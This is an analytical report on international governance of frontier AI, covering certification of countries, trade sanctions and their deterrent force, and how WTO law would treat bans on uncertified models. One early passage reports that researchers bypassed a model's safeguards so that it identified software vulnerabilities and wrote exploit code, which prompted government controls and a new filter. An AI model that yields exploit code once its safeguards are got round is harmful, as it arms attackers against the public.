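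An import ban on uncertified models would be easier to apply than an export ban on a particular country. A government could order companies in its territory to stop offering the models, and most businesses would probably obey, although a determined user could disguise their location. Under an export ban, the target country's companies could reach the model through software from another country. A ban based on nationality seems almost impossible to apply to a public service without shutting it down.

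The dispute is also an example of a contested accusation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that several weaker models could do the same things, and that the bypass therefore exposed no unusual danger. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter had given no details of its concern. There was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before a government should act.

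The pressure changed the company's behaviour. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, quicker warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back online the next day.

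An AI company with a popular product can lose a lot of money in 18 days, so it has a strong reason to settle. A foreign government would probably hold out longer, especially if giving in would look like surrender. Foreign customers also learned that an order from Washington could cut them off overnight. That may make other countries keener to have shared rules, or to develop their own models so that nobody can threaten to cut off their access.

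### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The US government opposes bodies like the proposed IAIO. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But the day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration seems less opposed to checking other countries than to letting an international organisation make rules for American companies.

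China says it wants global governance of AI, preferably through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk. But it also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, emphasising the spread of the technology and its benefits. China would probably call a trade ban on uncertified countries coercive unless it had helped to write the standards.

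The two governments' statements therefore leave room for shared testing methods, which they might discuss in their new dialogue, but very little room for penalties that others could impose on them.

### Retaliation

China has shown that it can retaliate forcefully against American trade restrictions. In late September 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, cars and electronics. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their measures, the American one until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

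This is how *q* falls in practice. A government may impose a sanction that costs its own exporters $1 billion, but it will reconsider if it expects retaliation to cost another $10 billion. The target can avoid sanctions by persuading enough members that the breach isn't worth a trade war, even one they would win. After the November 2026 chip rule, China again promised countermeasures but didn't specify them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

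Sanctions can also hurt companies in the country that imposes them. The Vanguard USA cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for its newest chips. The United States can therefore bear this restriction while chips are scarce, but it might hurt much more in a weaker market.

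### A club of willing states

If the two leading AI powers won't join at first, other countries could begin without them. Trager and colleagues recommend considering a small group that plans to expand. They argue that a small agreement may be necessary to get anything done soon. It could also help negotiations on a larger one, because a country that blocked the larger agreement could no longer prevent all progress and would face a group whose rules it had not helped to write.

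The club could include the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, which already test models together. Its members would have large markets and some control over the chip supply chain. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But most frontier models come from the United States and China, so the club's first certification decisions would be about countries much more powerful than most of its members.

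If the club refused to certify the United States, companies in member countries would lose access to many of the best models, while American companies would keep it. The US government might also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. A club would be more likely to survive if it began by requiring only what American developers already do, such as publishing test methods and reporting serious incidents. It could add requirements as it gained members.

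The other objection to a club is that rich countries would write rules for everyone else. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and that seven countries belonged to all of them. A country with no AI industry might have to pay for a regulator, or lose access to chips and models, because of a danger created by companies in California or Hangzhou.

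Trager and colleagues accept that many countries lack meaningful representation. They want a core group of frontier and non-frontier states to manage the negotiations, with input from all UN members. They also want an international body to share safe AI technology and spread its benefits. These proposals would help, but promises to share technology are hard to enforce. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their own commitments. A club could make its offer more believable by providing computing power or safety staff before it imposed any trade restrictions.

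### Who could be punished

The deterrence condition holds most easily for countries that depend on trade and have little to gain from cheating. The next table uses the same detection rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 5% for three imaginary countries, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Country | Gain from cheating | Cost of sanction | Chance members impose it | Extra expected loss from cheating | Result |
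|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer of AI | 1 | 10 | 90% | 4 | Complies |
| Middle-sized data centre hub | 20 | 100 | 80% | 36 | Complies |
| Leading AI power | 300 | 400 | 30% | 54 | Cheats |

The leading power would lose the most from a full trade ban, but members are much less likely to impose one on it. It also gains far more from cheating, because it has developers that could use the extra freedom to build a frontier model. Even with perfect detection and no false alarms, its expected loss would rise only to $120 billion. Trade sanctions therefore work best against the countries least likely to build a dangerous model. They could still stop those countries from becoming havens for developers avoiding stricter rules at home.

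History gives another reason to doubt that sanctions would restrain the leading powers. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. When President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that believed advanced AI would decide future wars might see no substitute for it.

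The finding does not prove that such a restriction is impossible, because there have been few technologies of this kind and governments may fear losing control of AI in a way they never feared losing control of a tank. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves consider it too soon to tell which of three forms of governance is most feasible: a non-proliferation agreement with rules on how governments use AI, verified restrictions on everyone, or an international monopoly on advanced AI. The non-proliferation agreement has the strongest precedent.

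Trager helped write both this paper and the IAIO proposal, and the two are compatible if the IAIO's standards don't require a major power to give up a military advantage. Such a government would give up very little by requiring developers to test whether their public models help novices make biological weapons, and the rule would also protect its own population. It would give up much more by capping the computing power of its best models. Trade pressure has a reasonable chance of changing the government's decision about the test, but probably not about the cap.

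## What world trade law permits

The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised one another not to block imports without a good reason. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can complain to a panel, usually of three trade specialists. In an appendix to the IAIO proposal, Trager and colleagues argue that controls on AI products and on inputs such as chips are "prima facie" (at first sight) compatible with trade law.

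To test that view, suppose a certified country bans three imports because the AI behind them comes from an uncertified country: a chatbot subscription, a car with a driver-assistance model, and a medicine whose designers used an AI model to choose the molecule.

### Goods, services and downloads

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers the car and the medicine because they are goods. It generally forbids import bans and forbids most export bans, so refusing to sell chips to uncertified countries would also need a legal defence.

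A chatbot that runs on computers abroad is almost certainly a service, so it falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which is looser than the rules for goods. A member must not favour one foreign country's services over another's, but it has to open its market only to the kinds of services it has listed. Many governments wrote their lists in the 1990s and included data processing and other computer services, but not AI.

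Countries' existing commitments under the WTO's services agreement, the GATS, probably cover chatbots, even though the wording is old. In 2009 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, ruled that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included music sent over the internet, although China said it had meant only physical products. Trager and colleagues cite this dispute as a reason to assume that existing rules apply to AI, but they accept that the point is debatable. In a 2005 case about online gambling, the Appellate Body held that completely banning a service listed in a country's commitments amounts to a quota of zero, which the GATS prohibits unless the country has a valid defence.

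A model that customers download is harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded file is a good or a service. From 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on downloads, but that agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). A government could therefore try charging duties on uncertified models instead of banning them. But by May, 60 members had backed a separate agreement that permanently bans duties on downloads.

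### Two identical pills

The exporting country would complain of discrimination. Under the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives an advantage to one country's product must also give it to the "like product" of every other member. Panels judge likeness mainly by a product's physical properties, its uses, consumers' preferences and its customs classification. By these criteria, two pills with the same ingredients are alike even if the laboratories used different AI models.

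In 1991, a panel under the GATT, which predates the WTO, took this approach to an American ban on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. It ruled against the ban partly because the fishing method did not change the tuna, though governments never adopted its report. The ban on the chatbot is easier to defend, because an untested model may be more dangerous to its users. In 2001, in a dispute over asbestos, the Appellate Body accepted that a health risk can help show that two products are not alike.

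An older case is closer to the IAIO's method of certifying countries, because an IAIO certificate would also depend on the exporting country's laws. Belgium charged a levy on foreign goods bought by its public bodies unless the exporting country had a family-allowance system like its own. Norway and Denmark complained, and in 1952 a panel found that Belgium could not make equal treatment depend on another country's social laws.

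The ban on the car and the medicine therefore probably breaks the rules unless an exception applies, and the importing government has to prove that one does. Trager and colleagues rely mainly on those exceptions, so they may still be right about the outcome, but the burden of proof matters when the evidence is weak.

The US government told the WTO in December 2025 that it no longer supported the most-favoured-nation principle, according to a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025). The principle remains in the WTO agreements until members change it.

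### Technical regulations and international standards

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) has its own rules for technical regulations, which are mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or for "related" production methods. The agreement covers only goods, so it does not apply to the chatbot. A rule that every car's driver-assistance model must pass a particular test would be a technical regulation.

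A ban on a medicine because of the AI model used to design it would probably not count as a technical regulation under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body considered an EU ban on seal products that made exceptions for some hunts, including those by Inuit communities. It held that rules about who had hunted a seal, and why, did not set product characteristics. It did not decide how closely a production method must relate to a product for rules about that method to count as technical regulations.

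This classification can help governments because panels presume that a technical regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues an aim such as safety or national security and follows a relevant international standard. The complaining country can try to rebut that presumption. The presumption also doesn't cover discrimination, so a government that applied an international standard strictly to foreign cars and leniently to domestic ones could still lose.

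Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could write these standards. The TBT Agreement has no official list of acceptable bodies, but an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO and IEC meet that requirement. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat the rules of a dolphin-protection agreement as an international standard because countries could join the agreement only if the existing parties invited them.

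A club of willing states that chose its own members would also fail to qualify as an international standards body under WTO rules. An IAIO open to every WTO member could qualify, but its main standards would describe how governments should regulate AI. For a rule on the car to be presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, the IAIO would also need a standard for driver-assistance models.

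### Protecting life and health

Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. A panel decides whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of its aim, its contribution to that aim and its effect on trade. The panel then asks whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues think the dangers of AI are easily important enough. They also expect a ban based on agreed international standards to pass the test if it reduces the danger effectively, though they acknowledge that much depends on its design. The three imports show how much:

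| Import | How the ban might protect people | Alternative the exporter could propose |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Makes a model that might help build biological weapons harder to reach | Test that model and admit it if it passes |
| Car with a driver-assistance model | Keeps a possibly unsafe model off the road | Test the model before sale, along with the brakes |
| Medicine designed with AI | Puts pressure on the exporting country; the medicine itself may be harmless | Ban the uncertified AI service but admit the medicine |

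Even a necessary measure is not permitted if a government applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or uses it as disguised protectionism. The WTO's Appellate Body developed this test in a dispute over shrimp and sea turtles.

The United States banned shrimp from foreign waters if the fishing methods did not meet its standards for protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained (Musto and Redgwell, 2017). The US government certified whole countries. In practice, a country with sea turtles in its fishing grounds had to make its trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets.

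The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a government may sometimes make imports depend on the exporting country's policies. It accepted that the American measure fell under Article XX's clause on conserving natural resources, which is easier to satisfy than the necessity test. But the United States lost because of how it had applied the ban:

- It demanded essentially the same programme as its own, without asking whether another would protect turtles equally well in local conditions.
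- It turned away shrimp caught with the devices if they came from the waters of an uncertified country.
- It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four that complained.
- It gave countries in the wider Caribbean three years to adapt and the others only about four months.
- It gave countries that it refused to certify no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal.

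The United States kept its ban but began to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and it offered negotiations and technical help. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith, but did not have to reach an agreement before restricting imports.

The IAIO plan does quite well by these standards. Many governments would negotiate the rules, and poorer countries would get help in meeting them. The plan's main weakness is its treatment of careful developers in uncertified countries, who would be in the same position as trawlers that used turtle excluder devices in uncertified waters. Banning their products could be unjustifiable discrimination even if the IAIO had judged their country's regulator correctly.

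Importing countries could reduce this risk by letting a developer with a negligent government qualify through direct inspection. That would be fairer to the developer, but it would weaken the pressure on the government. A country could leave its regulator without staff or money, and its largest developer could still qualify.

### Who judges a claim of national security

Trager and colleagues also point to the security exceptions in Article XXI of the GATT and Article XIV bis of the GATS. These let a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or comes "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments have long disagreed about whether anyone else may judge a member's use of these exceptions.

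The first ruling on the question came in 2019 and concerned Russia. From 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods that crossed its territory to reach other countries. By 2016, road and rail shipments to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had to enter Russia from Belarus and needed special seals and registration cards, and some goods could not cross at all. After Ukraine complained, Russia argued that a panel had no power to review a security claim. The United States, which took part as a third party, also argued that the panel could not rule on the claim.

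The panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, which it treated as a question of fact. An emergency could be an armed conflict, a latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Political or economic disagreements were not enough by themselves. The panel supported this reading with records from 1947, when the American delegate warned that a general exception for security "would permit anything under the sun". *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the panel's report at length.

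Once it had found an emergency, the panel was much more lenient. It asked whether Russia had described its security interests in good faith and whether the restrictions were a plausible way to protect them. It let Russia judge whether the restrictions were necessary, and Russia won on this defence. The panel added that the further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail a government must give about its security interests.

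A trade measure must still have a plausible connection to the emergency. In 2020, another panel accepted that the rift between Saudi Arabia and Qatar was an emergency, but found that it did not explain why Saudi Arabia had failed to prosecute people who pirated a Qatari broadcaster's sports channels.

The United States lost a similar argument in 2022. It had put tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, claiming that imports were weakening industries its security depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and WTO panels rejected the American defence, according to Asia Times' *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* (2023). The panels did not consider worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium serious enough to be an emergency in international relations.

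A ban on uncertified chatbots looks more like the steel tariffs than the Russian restrictions. The general danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon probably isn't an emergency in international relations, though an actual attack or a severe crisis between two AI powers might be. Refusing to sell advanced chips to another country's military is easier to defend, because the clause on military supplies doesn't require an emergency.

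A government could also cite its duties under the UN Charter, since the security exceptions cover actions taken to meet them. For example, Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to control materials and technology that terrorists could use to make biological weapons. This argument would be strongest for sanctions on a model that had clearly failed the biological weapons test, and weak for sanctions on any other AI product from the same country.

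The US government wants to take decisions about the security exceptions away from WTO panels. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of those exceptions. Shaw (2026) testified to Congress that the US reform package from December 2025 maintained that each member judges its own security claims. A US paper quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) calls litigation over essential security "futile".

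An authoritative interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members, or 125 of the 166. If the American view won, an IAIO member could defend its ban simply by invoking security, but so could a country that wanted to shut out certified American models.

### Proof when the tests are uncertain

A panel could consult experts about the evidence but would not retest an AI model itself. In the asbestos dispute, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists and does not have to quantify the risk. Scientific uncertainty about AI would therefore not automatically defeat a ban.

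Uncertain test results cause more legal trouble when a government interprets them differently for different countries. Suppose a model fails the biological weapons test if it helps novices by more than 10 percentage points. A domestic model and a foreign one both score 12 points, with confidence intervals from 2 to 22. If the government passes the domestic model because its true effect might be below 10, but fails the foreign model because its estimate is above 10, it will struggle to explain the difference. A rule for interpreting unclear results, published before the tests, would be a good defence against an accusation of discrimination.

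The exporting country would also want the test records, a chance to comment on them, written reasons and a way to appeal. For an IAIO certificate, much of the evidence would concern the regulator. A panel could easily check whether the law requires safety tests, but it would have as much trouble as the IAIO's own evaluators in telling whether the regulator was lenient.

The evidence must also be recent. The EU lost part of a case brought by Malaysia over limits on palm oil biofuels, partly because it had not reviewed the data behind the limits in time. In June 2026, Malaysia and Indonesia were still questioning whether the EU had complied with the palm oil rulings, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*. Data on AI would go out of date much faster, so an importing country that kept using an old compute threshold could face the same criticism.

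Secret evidence is a further problem. The security exceptions let a member withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security, so an accused country could refuse to show its records and an accuser could refuse to show its intelligence. Russia described its emergency to the panel largely in hypothetical terms and still won, because the conflict with Ukraine was public knowledge. A government could not rely on public knowledge if only an intelligence agency had found an undeclared data centre. Under the life and health exception, an importing government that kept such evidence secret would probably fail to prove its case.

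### What a ruling is worth without an appeal court

Normally, WTO members adopt a panel's report, the losing government has a reasonable time to comply, and the winner can get permission to retaliate if the loser doesn't. But either side can appeal before the report is adopted, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members.

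On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again. It argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations not in the agreements, and recalled 56 examples it had listed in October.

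A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal force. The Mail & Guardian reports 25 of these "appeals into the void". The United States appealed the steel rulings this way in early 2023. In February 2026 it did the same with a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

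Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The European Union, China, Britain, Japan and Canada belong to it, but the United States does not.

The value of a ruling on an AI ban would therefore depend on which countries were involved. If China challenged an EU ban and won, the EU would be bound by its commitment to accept the result after any arbitration. If China won a case against an American ban, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. So trade law would constrain a club of middle-sized powers more than it would constrain the United States. Even a blocked ruling could strengthen the winner's position in negotiations, but it would not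 authorise retaliation.

Two pending disputes concern measures similar to parts of the IAIO plan. In September 2026, WTO members agreed to set up a panel on Russia's complaint about the EU's carbon border charge, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). In November, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties, including one of 12.5% that followed an investigation into alleged forced labour. The United States objected, but the rules don't let it block a second request by itself.

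IAIO members could also ask the WTO for permission in advance. The Kimberley Process, which certifies that rough diamonds have not financed rebel groups, requires its participants to trade rough diamonds only with one another. In 2003, WTO members granted a waiver for this restriction. A waiver for AI would remove much of the legal uncertainty, but members usually grant waivers by consensus, so the United States or China could object.

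### Trade clauses that protect source code

Some trade agreements could hinder inspections. In the USMCA, the United States, Mexico and Canada agreed not to demand access to source code owned by another member's companies, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for selling the software. Regulators may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

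Canada could therefore ask an American developer for its code while investigating an incident, but it could not require all American developers to hand over their training code before selling a chatbot. It is less clear whether the clause permits re-running a random sample of a developer's training, because lawyers could dispute whether a routine check is a "specific" inspection. The clause doesn't mention model weights. No programmer writes them, so they probably aren't source code, but a developer could argue that they form part of an algorithm.

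Other trade agreements restrict regulators less. The source-code clause in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain confirms that the agreement's general and security exceptions can apply to certification procedures. An AI treaty could include similar wording, or state that its inspections do not breach its members' trade agreements.

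The IAIO plan avoids much of this problem because American regulators would inspect American developers, and the clauses protect only foreign-owned software. The clauses would matter more if an importing country stopped trusting a certificate and wanted to inspect foreign developers itself.

The WTO members' separate agreement on electronic commerce contains no source-code clause. The United States withdrew its support for one in October 2023, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic debate on technology regulation. Some newer digital-trade agreements mention AI. In 2020, for example, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand agreed to try to promote frameworks for its safe and responsible use, but they set no test that models must pass and gave nobody a right to inspect them.
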